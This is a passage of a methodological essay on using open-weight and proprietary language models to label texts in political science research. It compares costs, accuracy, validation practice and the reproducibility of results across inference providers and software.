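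All the texts in a labelling job are available from the start, so a program can keep a hundred requests waiting at the GPU until the last text is done. A chatbot operator needs faster responses, which raises the cost. In *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, Patil required that 99% of requests get their first token within 0.3 seconds and set a similar limit on the speed of the rest. This made the cost 13% to 91% higher than at full load, depending on the model. A researcher who can wait five seconds for a label can ignore such limits, use the machine at full capacity and switch it off at the end. Patil compares this to renting a car for a two-week road trip, whereas a taxi would be better for a single trip to the shops.

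Patil's dollar figures do not transfer directly to labelling, because labelling prompts are often long and the answers short. The formula divides the rental bill by output tokens alone, although the GPU also has to process the input. When Patil lengthened requests to 4,096 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens, the cost per million output tokens more than doubled at 25 requests a second and more than tripled at 100. For labelling, dividing the bill by the number of texts is more useful.

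Prompt caching lowers the cost further, as it does with an API. In a test where prompts shared their first 200 tokens, it reduced the cost at full load by 20% to 22%. The saving should be larger when prompts share a long codebook, because the shared text makes up more of each prompt.

A fully used GPU saves far more when compared with the leading proprietary models in Patil, which charged $12 to $30 per million output tokens, than when compared with a small one. For requests shaped like Patil's, GPT-6 Luna costs $0.70 per million output tokens with the input included, or $0.35 with the batch discount. The cheapest of the 42 runs cost $0.21 per million. That is 14 cents less than the batch price, so a team would have to process billions of tokens before the saving paid for a day of someone's work.

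### How much work does a small team have?

Knoop and Holtmann are more optimistic about gaming cards. They tested three cards with four open-weight models, in 79 combinations of model, card and settings, and concluded that these cards can replace commercial services for most work in small and medium-sized companies. Their measurements are useful, especially for queued work. The cheapest card, the RTX 5060 Ti, produced the most tokens per dollar of purchase price when it handled short prompts in parallel. It was slow to start answering, which matters little for queued work, but its 16 GB of memory limits it to smaller models.

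The economic conclusion depends on the assumed volume. Their formula is the same as that of Pan and colleagues, counted in days:

days to break even = hardware ÷ (tokens per day × (API price per token − own cost per token))

They calculate break-even times for 30 million tokens a day, which they describe as typical of a small team or department with moderate use. At that volume, the $2,000 RTX 5090 breaks even after 59 days against GPT-5 mini and after 292 days against the cheaper GPT-5 nano.

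Thirty million tokens a day is about 22 million words, so each person in a team of 20 would have to send and receive more than a million words daily. A labelling project can reach this volume, but the team would have to repeat the 100,000-article job, which takes 305 million tokens, every ten days. Because labelling is mostly input, which cost only $0.05 per million tokens with GPT-5 nano, the card would then take nearly three and a half years to pay for itself instead of 292 days.

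The card could easily handle this load. Thirty million tokens a day is an average of 347 a second, about 5% of its output in the fastest test. Few small teams would have enough work to use much more of the card's capacity.

Knoop and Holtmann also write that self-hosting costs 40 to 200 times less than the cheapest APIs, but their comparison counts only electricity for self-hosting. A $2,000 card that processes 30 million tokens a day for two years costs $0.09 per million tokens before electricity. GPT-5 nano costs $0.23 in their calculation, two and a half times as much. If the card costs $5,000, it also comes to $0.23 per million tokens before electricity, so self-hosting no longer saves money.

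### A million short texts

A political scientist who wants to label a million social media posts or survey answers can make reasonable estimates of cost and time from *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026). Hilbig ran nine models on the same 34 labelling tasks, which contained 16,425 texts in total. Labelling all the texts cost about $4 with OpenAI's small gpt-5.4-nano and about $71 with gpt-5.5. The open-weight models ran on a MacBook with an M2 Pro chip and 32 GB of memory. For a typical task of 500 texts, Google's Gemma 4 26B took 7 minutes and the more accurate Gemma 4 31B took 29.

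Scaled up to a million texts, the labelling would cost $244 with gpt-5.4-nano and about $4,300 with gpt-5.5. The laptop would take 10 days with Gemma 4 26B, which was about as accurate as gpt-5.4-nano, and 40 days with Gemma 4 31B. If the laptop draws 100 watts, the electricity would cost about $4 for the shorter run and $15 for the longer one.

A third option is to rent a GPU, though the cost estimate is rougher. gpt-5.5 cost $0.0043 per text, and OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens for it, so the average prompt was at most about 860 tokens long. Patil's requests, with 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens, are similar enough for an estimate. At $0.21 per million output tokens, a million such requests cost $54 with Qwen3-30B. The machine Patil rented has two H100s and, with a copy of the model on each, would finish them in about four hours.

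| Option | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano through the API | $244 | Depends on how many requests run in parallel |
| gpt-5.5 through the API | $4,300 | Depends on how many requests run in parallel |
| Gemma 4 26B on a laptop | About $4 in electricity | 10 days |
| Gemma 4 31B on a laptop | About $15 in electricity | 40 days |
| Qwen3-30B on two rented H100s | About $54, plus setup | About 4 hours |

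The APIs took 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per text when Hilbig sent the texts one at a time. At that speed a million texts would take 10 to 20 days, no faster than the laptop with Gemma 4 26B. Sending many requests in parallel is much faster. The batch discount also lowers the cost of using the expensive model. Hilbig processed 7,605 texts with gpt-5.5 at the discounted rate for about $14, so a million would cost roughly $1,860.

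The laptop can go faster too, if the researcher puts ten texts into each prompt. Gemma 4 26B then needs about 4 minutes for 500 texts instead of 7, so a million would take under six days. But the model has to return ten labels in the right order and format, and sometimes it fails. On Mexican requests for government information, which could have several labels each, 72% of its answers were unusable. A trial run on a few hundred texts would show the problem before the full run.

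The laptop is the cheapest option for this job because its owner has already paid for it. Self-hosting on it saves money from the first text, as long as the researcher can spare the machine for ten days and will not have to start over with a new codebook. The same is true at a university that already has a computing cluster with free GPU time. Renting the H100s would save $190 compared with gpt-5.4-nano, but a researcher who has never set up a model server could easily spend a day doing so.

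Buying a new card is much harder to justify. A team that bought one for $5,000 instead of paying for gpt-5.4-nano would need more than 20 jobs of a million texts each to recover the price, even if electricity and staff were free. A team that would otherwise pay full price for gpt-5.5 would recover it during the second job, if a model small enough to run on the card labels the texts well enough.

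## Are open-weight models accurate enough for research tasks?

Open-weight models are accurate enough for many of the labelling tasks that political scientists face. An open-weight model that runs on a good laptop is on average almost as accurate as the leading proprietary models, and more accurate on some tasks. The gap widens when the codebook is long and has many categories. But every model, open or proprietary, does badly on some tasks, and small labelling errors can change a study's conclusion, so researchers have to test a model on hand-labelled texts before relying on it.

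### Thirty-four tasks on one laptop

Hilbig measured how accurately language models label texts in 34 tasks taken from published political science papers and public datasets. Some tasks need only a yes or no, such as whether a tweet by a member of Congress is uncivil. Others have long codebooks, such as one that sorts British survey answers into 50 issues. For most tasks, Hilbig drew 500 texts that people had already labelled, gave every model the same texts and instructions, and compared the models' labels with the human ones.

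The main measure was the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of assigned labels that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 tweets are uncivil, and a model flags 120 tweets, of which 80 are uncivil. Precision is 0.67, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.73. The model labels 94% of the tweets correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would label 90% correctly, so accuracy is not very informative when a label is rare. For tasks with several categories, Hilbig averaged their F1 scores so that a rare category counted as much as a common one.

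| Model | How it ran | Mean F1 | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Proprietary API | 0.668 | 77.7% |
| gpt-5.5 | Proprietary API | 0.660 | 77.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open-weight, on the laptop | 0.648 | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight, through an API | 0.647 | 77.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Open-weight, on the laptop | 0.639 | 76.2% |
| gpt-5.4-nano | Proprietary API | 0.632 | 74.8% |
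| Mistral Small 24B | Open-weight, on the laptop | 0.629 | 74.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | Open-weight, on the laptop | 0.608 | 74.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | Open-weight, on the laptop | 0.593 | 74.4% |

Gemma 4 31B scored 0.012 below gpt-5.5, but that gap could be due to which tasks Hilbig included. Resampling the tasks gave a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.033, which includes zero. The gap of 0.020 between Gemma and Claude Sonnet is less likely to be due to the choice of tasks, since its interval, from 0.005 to 0.038, excludes zero.

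Hilbig also compared the best API model on each task with the best local one. The API model was ahead by 0.015 on average, but a local model did as well or better on 9 of the 34 tasks. The API models include DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights are public. If one counts it as open-weight, open-weight models came first on 11 tasks and proprietary models on 23.

On simple tasks, with short instructions and fewer than three labels in regular use, the gap almost disappeared, with the best API model averaging 0.740 and the best local model 0.735. The gap was wider on complex tasks, with at least eight labels in use or several answers per text, where the scores were 0.605 and 0.555. Researchers with long codebooks therefore have the best reason to pay for a proprietary model.

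Scores depended far more on the task than on the model. The highest score on any task was 0.974, for deciding whether one statement about a political event follows from another. The highest score for spotting populist rhetoric in Italian party manifestos was only 0.455, although the model that achieved it, Mistral Small, classified 90% of the sentences correctly. Mistral Small is an open-weight model, so paying for one of the proprietary models would not have helped.

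### How firm is the 0.015 gap?

The figure assumes that the researcher uses the best model for every task. Hilbig could identify those models only because the correct labels were already known, and a researcher choosing in advance will sometimes choose wrong. Selecting the top scorers after the fact also inflates their scores, because the top scorer among similarly good models is partly lucky. This could favor the local side slightly, since it had five models and the API side had four. If each side uses one model for all tasks, the gap is the 0.020 between Claude Sonnet and Gemma.

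Some of the datasets have been public for years, so the models' training data may include the texts and their labels, which would inflate the scores. Hilbig could not rule this out for any of the models. Each model also labelled each text only once, so the scores do not measure how much a model's answers vary between runs.

OpenAI's models had the advantage of being able to reason before answering, while Hilbig turned reasoning off for the local models and ran most of them at 4 bits per weight. The local models might score higher with reasoning on, but the laptop would then take much longer.

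All of these scores come from prompts with one text each. With ten texts per prompt, the local models' average F1 changed by between −0.025 and +0.010, counting unusable answers as failures, but some combinations of model and task did much worse. On news stories about American protests, Qwen3 30B returned unusable answers for 51% of the texts. In a separate test of OpenAI's models on the same task, gpt-5.5, a flagship model, failed on 68% of the texts.

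### Sarcasm and very small models

Very small models can do well on plain text but fail almost completely on irony. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) introduced ContentBench, a test in which models sort short posts about academic papers into five categories: sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, neutral questions and descriptions of procedure. Half of the 1,000 posts are spread evenly over the categories. The other half are all sarcastic, chosen because GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, had misclassified them. In one post from the balanced half, the writer gushes over a mindfulness exercise that raised exam scores by 0.8 points out of 100. Only 11 of the 59 models recognised the sarcasm, and the others labelled the post as praise.

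Haman tested only cheap models, with input prices of at most $0.15 per million tokens, in September 2025. Ten of them agreed with the reference labels on at least 97% of the posts, at a cost of $1.18 to $5.10 per 50,000 posts. The differences on the sarcastic half were enormous:

| Model | Type | Sarcastic posts recognised | Cost per 50,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Proprietary | 100% | $5.10 |
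| GLM 4 32B | Open-weight | 98.8% | $1.47 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open-weight | 96.6% | Free tier |
| Gemma 3 12B | Open-weight | 53.4% | Free tier |
| GPT-4o mini | Proprietary | 25.8% | $2.31 |
| GPT-5 nano | Proprietary | 4.6% | $0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Open-weight | 4.2% | $0.30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Open-weight | 1.0% | Free tier |

Gemma 3 27B recognised nearly all of the sarcasm in Haman's test, and it would fit on a good gaming card because its weights need only about 14 GB at 4 bits. Haman points to Llama 3.2 3B as evidence that researchers do not yet have a credible local model for categories such as irony, but this applies to models small enough for a computer without a GPU, not to Gemma 3 27B. Two of OpenAI's small proprietary models failed the same test, though GPT-5 nano might have done better with more reasoning, because Haman kept the GPT-5 models' reasoning to a minimum.

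The high scores measure agreement with other models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and both supplied the reference labels along with Claude Opus 4.1. Haman kept a post only if all three agreed, then checked every label by hand. Requiring agreement removes borderline cases, which are common in real posts and cause disagreement among human coders. The procedure may also have helped Google's models, which took the top four places, because a related model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote half of the posts and supplied a label for every one.

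### Bigger models and cleverer prompts

Researchers often hear that they should use the largest model they can run, put labelled examples in the prompt, tell the model it is an expert and ask it to think step by step. *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) tested this advice on six open-weight models and four tasks. The tasks covered governments' approval of proposals in EU Council debates, references to climate impacts in European Parliament speeches, the tone of economic news and the topics of New Zealand parliamentary speeches. All models ran at 4-bit precision on the same type of GPU.

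A different model came first on each task. Overall, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the smallest of the six, tied for first with Qwen 3 32B, while Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B came last. The top two were the newest models in the test and the bottom two the oldest, so release date was a better guide to performance than size. Even among the DeepSeek R1 models, the 8-billion-weight version scored higher than the 70-billion-weight version. McLaren and colleagues found only afterwards that DeepSeek had built the different sizes on unrelated base models.

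Changing the prompt had inconsistent effects. Adding labelled examples raised DeepSeek R1's F1 on the climate task from 0.39 to 0.68, but lowered the average scores of the two strongest models by 0.03 to 0.04. On the climate task, Llama 3.1 scored 0.57 with a plain prompt, 0.64 when told to think step by step, and 0.23 when told it was an expert political scientist.

Some of these swings probably come from small samples. The climate task has 1,037 sentences, but only about 112 mention environmental impacts, and the last question, whether the impact is near or distant, applies to only about 45 of those. A few changed answers on that question can move the score a lot. The models also ran at their default temperatures, mostly between 0.6 and 1.0, which adds chance variation. Still, Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, reached a similar conclusion on two other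 tasks. Adding a little context to the prompt produced most of the improvement, while adding more helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

### When does training a small model beat prompting a large one?

Before chatbots, researchers usually labelled a sample of texts by hand and used it to train a small model such as DistilBERT or DeBERTa. These models take in a passage and return a category instead of writing text, and they are small enough to run on almost any computer.

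*Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues, 2025) found that the older method of training a classifier on hand-labelled examples still worked best, and recommended it to researchers. Three assistants labelled 1,000 tweets from American news organisations for each of two tasks: deciding whether a tweet was political, and whether it mentioned an "exemplar", a person who illustrates or comments on the story. DistilBERT, trained on these labels, had the highest score on both tasks. GPT-4 matched it on political content, but found only about a tenth of the exemplars when given a generic prompt and no examples. The open-weight models, which included Llama 3.1 8B and a 13-billion-weight model based on Llama 2, were sometimes within a few points of GPT-4 and sometimes ahead of it.

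Researchers can also fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further on labelled examples. In *Rethinking Scale*, Carammia, Iacus and Porro (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to sort European Parliament questions into policy areas. Before fine-tuning, the model got 37% right with a simple prompt, as did GPT-4. After training on 1,272 labelled questions, it got 75% of new ones right. GPT-4 reached 76%, but only with a method that took 20 calls per question. Trained human coders agree on these categories only about 70% of the time, so neither model had much room to improve.

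A single prompt now gives about the accuracy that used to take fine-tuning or 20 calls. Two of Hilbig's tasks use the same system of policy areas. Without training examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 74% right on American party platforms and gpt-5.5 got 77% right on reports to Congress. The comparison is rough because these texts differ from European Parliament questions.

Models trained on labelled data are still more accurate than prompted models on most specialised tasks. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the models in 24 recent language-processing papers with Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026 that returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. Jev received the papers' label definitions but no labelled examples. It matched or beat the original model on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where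 the original had been trained on the paper's labelled data. They chose 15 of the papers because they looked hard, so prompting would probably do better on a typical set of tasks. Clef, an open-weight competitor to Jev, succeeded and failed on much the same test sets.

Šuppa and Kopčan attribute 18 of the 34 shortfalls to unstated labelling rules, because labels often mean more than their names suggest. In one hate-speech dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of one's own group, whether or not the post calls for violence. Jev applied the label literally and assigned it to 85 posts, while the annotators had assigned it to 150. GPT-4's trouble with exemplars may have the same cause, since the researchers' definition includes people who only give an opinion on the story. A model can learn such a rule from examples even if nobody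 has written it down.

A few hundred labelled texts can be enough to train an open-weight model to nearly match the original method. On 13 test configurations, Šuppa and Kopčan gave several methods the same 500 labelled texts for training, plus some for validation, and measured how much of the gap between Jev and the original method each one closed. Small classifiers such as DeBERTa closed a median of 59% of that gap, while Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, closed 97%. They fine-tuned Qwen with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so it takes much less memory than retraining the whole model. Automatically rewriting Jev's questions and adding a simple statistical model on top closed 72%, at a median cost of $1.66 per search.

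The number of training labels a model needs varies widely with the task. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) found that DeBERTa overtook Jev on hate speech with 100 to 250 labels. For sorting users' requests by intent, DeBERTa needed 2,500 to 5,000 labels on one dataset and never clearly overtook Jev on another. A fine-tuned open-weight model with 4 billion weights needed at most 2,500 labels to overtake Jev on each of the five datasets, though its lead on one was marginal. Small models can also be good at placing texts on a scale. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), DeBERTa beat the best prompting method at measuring political grandstanding after training on 500 labelled pairs of texts.

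Training is therefore worthwhile when the project uses words in its own way, the codebook is final and the archive is large. If the labels have their ordinary meanings, or the team is still revising the codebook, prompting is easier, because the team can change a definition by revising the prompt, without relabelling hundreds of examples. Open weights also have a practical advantage for fine-tuning. A team can keep a fine-tuned Llama or Qwen model and, if the licence allows it, share it with other researchers, while a fine-tuned version of ChatGPT stays with OpenAI, as Carammia and colleagues point out.

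### How small labelling errors change conclusions

A difference of 0.015 in F1 sounds negligible, but researchers rarely stop at the labels. They use them to test whether, for example, one party talks about immigration more than another, and the result depends on where the errors fall. The share of texts that a model labels as positive is:

measured share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

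Suppose two parties each publish 1,000 statements, and 20% of each party's statements are about immigration. A model correctly flags 90% of these for each party. It also wrongly flags 2% of the first party's other statements and 7% of the second party's, perhaps because the second party often mentions borders when discussing trade. The measured shares are therefore 19.6% and 23.6%. This difference is statistically significant on a standard test (p ≈ 0.03), although the true difference is zero and the model labels about 94% of all the statements correctly. Labelling ten times as many statements would lower the p-value without correcting the error.

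Errors that are equally common in both groups instead shrink a real difference between them, so the researcher may miss it. The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by the gap between recall and the false-alarm rate.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets and ran 18 models on them, with at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They wrote 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. About half use information that came with the data, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. The others compare texts with and without a certain keyword.

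They tested every hypothesis with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, using the regression:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × group

Here p is the probability that a text has the label, and group is 0 or 1. If b differs significantly from zero, the groups differ. A model's labels led to a wrong conclusion if they produced a significant difference that the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. The overall error rate is the sum of the rates of these three errors divided by two, so that cases with and without a real difference count equally.

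| Model | Overall error rate | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 31% | 44% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 29% | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

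The smallest models did barely better than random labeling. Above about 30 billion parameters, larger models were only slightly better, and the best open-weight models scored within half a percentage point of GPT-4o.

Even models with good labelling scores could still lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 but led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The risk was highest for borderline results. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, model labels falsely showed a significant difference in nearly 70% of cases. Error rates also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for political ideology with some models.

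Baumann and colleagues held F1 constant in this part of the analysis and found that prompt style explained almost none of the variation. This doesn't necessarily contradict the large swings that McLaren and colleagues saw, because any effect that a prompt had by improving the labels counted towards F1 instead.

These rates probably overstate how often model labels seriously mislead. If the p-value is 0.049 with human labels and 0.051 with a model's, that counts as an error even though the results are nearly the same. Using 1,000 human labels and no model still gave an error rate of about 20%, because a small sample misses differences that show up in the full dataset. The models tested are also old, and newer ones should do better, since higher F1 generally went with fewer wrong conclusions. But Baumann and colleagues dropped texts on which the human coders disagreed, so real projects contain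 harder cases than their tests did.

A dishonest researcher could exploit this variation. By trying all the models and prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and for 70% using only the seven best models. They therefore recommend that researchers register their models and prompts before the analysis and publish the results of every combination they tried.

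They also compared 21 ways of using human labels to reduce errors. Analysing a random sample of only 100 human labels, without model labels, kept false differences to about 10%, compared with 30% to 38% for uncorrected model labels. But such a small sample misses many real differences. Statistical corrections that combine human and model labels also reduced false differences, but missed more real ones. Using human labels to pick the best model for each hypothesis lowered the overall error rate by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

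### How to choose a model by validation

Hilbig, McLaren and colleagues and Baumann and colleagues all recommend checking models against human labels. Their advice fits together into one procedure:

1. Write the codebook, have at least two people label the same texts, and clarify the definitions until they mostly agree. Then stop changing it.
2. Label 100 to 300 texts by hand for choosing a model, and a similar number as a test set. Put the test set away. Make sure that both sets contain enough examples of rare categories.
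3. Rule out models that the project cannot use because of memory, budget or confidentiality. From the rest, take at least two local models, one cheap API model and one flagship.
4. Run them all with the plain codebook as the prompt and one text at a time. Compare F1, recall for each category and the share of unusable answers.
5. If the best model is not good enough, add examples to the prompt. Try other wordings after that, and then consider fine-tuning on a separate set of labelled texts. Keep a record of every attempt.
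6. Run the final version once on the test set and report that score. The score from step 4 is too optimistic, because the team used those texts to make its choices.
7. Compare the model's errors across the groups in the study. If it raises more false alarms for one party than for another, a difference between the parties may come from the model.
8. Repeat the final analysis with a second model and a second prompt. If the conclusion changes, or the p-value is close to 0.05, label more texts by hand.
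9. Publish the exact model version, quantisation, settings and prompts, including those that did not make it into the final analysis.

A team can use a sample of this size to rule out bad models, but it is too small to rank the good ones. If a model gets 80% of 300 texts right, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way, which is several times the average difference between the best models in Hilbig's comparison. When two models are that close, the team can reasonably choose between them on price, confidentiality or reproducibility.

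## Does an open-weight model make results reproducible?

An open-weight model makes it possible to reproduce a result but doesn't guarantee it, because the output also depends on the software that runs the model, the settings, and sometimes what else the machine is processing at the time. Researchers who run the model on their own machine can control nearly all of this. Those who buy access to it from a hosting company control much less, perhaps little more than OpenAI's customers do.

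People can mean three things when they call a labelling project reproducible:

- The researcher runs the script again the next day, and every text gets the same label.
- Another team runs the same model with the same prompt two years later and gets the same labels.
- Another team uses a different model, gets somewhat different labels and reaches the same conclusion.

Most readers care about the conclusion because they want to learn about parties or newspapers, not a model. Identical labels are useful mainly for tracing why two results differ. They are not evidence of accuracy, because a program that labelled every article "taxation" would also produce identical labels each time it ran.

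### How proprietary models change and disappear

Two runs of a proprietary model can differ, even on the same day. Michaelov and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer fully deterministic output through their APIs. Outputs can vary even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, which should remove chance.

A bigger problem is that the company may have changed the model by the time a team tries to repeat the work. OpenAI updates ChatGPT regularly and has not always announced the changes. It has released three dated versions of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024, and the default version can change with each release. The scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of whether a number is prime changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions.

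Eventually the company withdraws the old version. Nobody can repeat the prime-number test on those two versions of GPT-3.5, because OpenAI has retired both. The European Open Source AI Index gives Claude Opus 3 as a more recent example. Each retirement leads to calls to keep the model available so that others can check past research, but the company has commercial reasons to switch it off.

A company can also alter the output without changing the model, by editing the hidden instructions and filters, letting the model search the web or tailoring answers to a user's earlier conversations. Suppose a researcher is studying incitement to violence and the company tightens its filter for violent text halfway through. The filter would block some of the most relevant posts, and the researcher would see only a rise in the share of unusable answers.

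*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises social scientists to record the model version and the prompt, but warns that old models and their outputs can still be hard to recover. It also warns that small differences in settings or computing environment can change the output of any model, open or proprietary.

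### Which scientific aims can a closed model serve?

Michaelov and colleagues group the difficulties with closed models into three problems. The versioning problem is that a researcher cannot be sure a model's name still refers to the same system. The credit assignment problem arises because a closed model is often a language model combined with other components. If the system does well at arithmetic, an outsider cannot tell whether the language model is good at arithmetic or the company has connected it to a calculator.

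The information restriction problem is that a closed model returns text, while many tests need the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. One such test concerns how a camper who forgot a pillow might use an old sweater. A model with some grasp of the physical world should assign a higher probability to filling the sweater with leaves than to filling it with water, even if neither is its top answer. With an open-weight model, a researcher can read both probabilities. Asking a closed model to state them is a poor substitute, because a model has no direct access to its own probabilities.

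Michaelov and colleagues then list what each kind of model is good enough for:

| Scientific aim | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only in principle, if one can solve the versioning problem | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if one can also solve the credit assignment problem | Yes |
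| Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only in principle, if one can solve all three problems | Yes |
| Explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings | No | Sometimes, but it may take the training data or code too |

They recommend open-weight models wherever possible. If a paper neither identifies a stable version nor justifies using a closed model, they think reviewers may reject it for that reason. They make an exception for research on how people interact with AI, which should generally study the products people use.

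The table covers studies of language models, but most labelling projects study something else. If a political scientist uses a model to label 10,000 manifesto sentences and checks a sample by hand, the resulting claim is about the manifestos and does not depend on how the model behaves next year. This use is closest to generating solutions that others can check, for which a closed model is enough, although the political scientist has checked only some of the labels. If the paper also concludes that the model is good at labelling manifestos, that claim is about the model, and the versioning problem applies.

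Michaelov and colleagues also write that companies hosting open-weight models for customers resolve the versioning problem. A large experiment published in August 2026 gives good reason to doubt this.

### A million classifications at temperature zero

Researchers often hear that they should use an open-weight model and set the temperature to zero to make their results reproducible. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026) tested whether this is enough in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*. They had eight models classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence. They sent the requests through OpenRouter, which passed them on to 33 hosting companies, and also ran five model configurations on their own hardware. In total they collected about a million classifications.

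When the researchers ran models on their own hardware, every sentence got the same label every time. Through OpenRouter, between 26% and 92% of the sentences got the same label every time, depending on the model.

Part of the variation in the labels arose because OpenRouter sent the same sentence to different companies, which ran the model differently. But for five of the eight models, most of it arose within a single company's service. Researchers can and should tell OpenRouter to use only one company, but the labels may still vary.

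The 26% sounds worse than it may be, because a sentence fails the test if even one of its 100 labels differs. If every sentence had a 1.3% chance of getting a stray label each time, only about 27% would get through 100 rounds unchanged:

0.987¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.27

Two complete runs would then differ on fewer than 3% of the sentences. In Hilbig's comparison, the best models mislabelled about 23% of the texts, so ordinary labelling mistakes would matter far more than differences between runs. Those differences probably cluster on borderline sentences, and there could be more or fewer of them than in this example.

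Random changes also do less harm than systematic ones. OpenRouter's choice of host is not purely random, because when one company's service goes down, its requests go to the others. A researcher who labels one party's manifestos on Monday and another's on Tuesday could end up with a different host for each party, and mistake the effect of changing hosts for a difference in ideology. Shuffling the texts before labelling them prevents this at no cost.

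### Why rounding can change a label

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so it has to round after each addition. The total can then depend on the order in which it adds the numbers.

Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4, 4, 4 and 4. The exact total is 1,246. If it adds the fours to 1,230 one at a time, it gets 1,234 after the first and rounds this to 1,230. The same happens with the other three, so the total stays at 1,230. If it adds the fours together first, it gets 16, then 1,246, which it rounds to 1,250.

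Suppose this total is the model's score for the label "left", and the score for "right" is 1,240. At temperature zero the model picks the label with the higher score, so it answers "right" if the computer adds the fours one at a time and "left" if it adds them together.

A language model adds up billions of products for each token, usually more accurately than in this example, and the errors are tiny compared with most gaps between token scores. They change which token is chosen only when two are nearly tied. But each token depends on the ones before it, so a single change can alter the rest of the text. A model that reasons for a thousand tokens before giving a label has many more chances to diverge than one that answers with a single word.

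The order of addition varies because of other people's requests, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from the American AI company Thinking Machines. The article shows that a GPU gets exactly the same result when it repeats exactly the same calculation for a language model. Many programmers are therefore mostly wrong to blame the GPU's thousands of parallel calculations, which may finish in a different order each time.

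The number of requests the server handles together varies. When there are many, each processing unit on the GPU can do a whole sum by itself. When there are few, some units would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several units and adds up their partial results, which is faster but changes the order of addition. Customers cannot see how busy the server is, so the output seems to them to vary at random.

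Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

They then rewrote the affected parts of the software so that the order of addition no longer depends on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The fix slowed the server. In a test of 1,000 requests to a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds, the first version of the fix took 55 and an improved version took 42.

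If the slowdown from 26 to 42 seconds applied to the earlier example of a million short texts on H100s rented by the hour, the bill would rise from $54 to about $87. That is cheap if exact repetition matters, but the researcher needs control of the server to make the change.

A team that runs its own server with standard software can see the same variation if it keeps a hundred requests queued, which is also the cheapest way to use a GPU. Sending one text at a time avoids most of the variation but costs more, because the GPU no longer processes many texts together. Submitting the same texts in the same order to an otherwise idle machine should also help, because the software then has the same requests to group each time.

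### The same weights in different software

Another team may get different results from the same weights on the same type of GPU if it runs them with a different program. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured this effect by running five open-weight models with six programs on an H100 GPU, at temperature zero, with 16-bit weights and one request at a time. They prepared the prompts themselves so that every program would get the same text.

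These are some of the scores, in per cent, on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Transformers is the reference program, and Ollama is a program popular with people who run models on their own computers.

| Model | Transformers | llama.cpp | SGLang | Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 74.3 |
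| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 78.5 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 61.9 |

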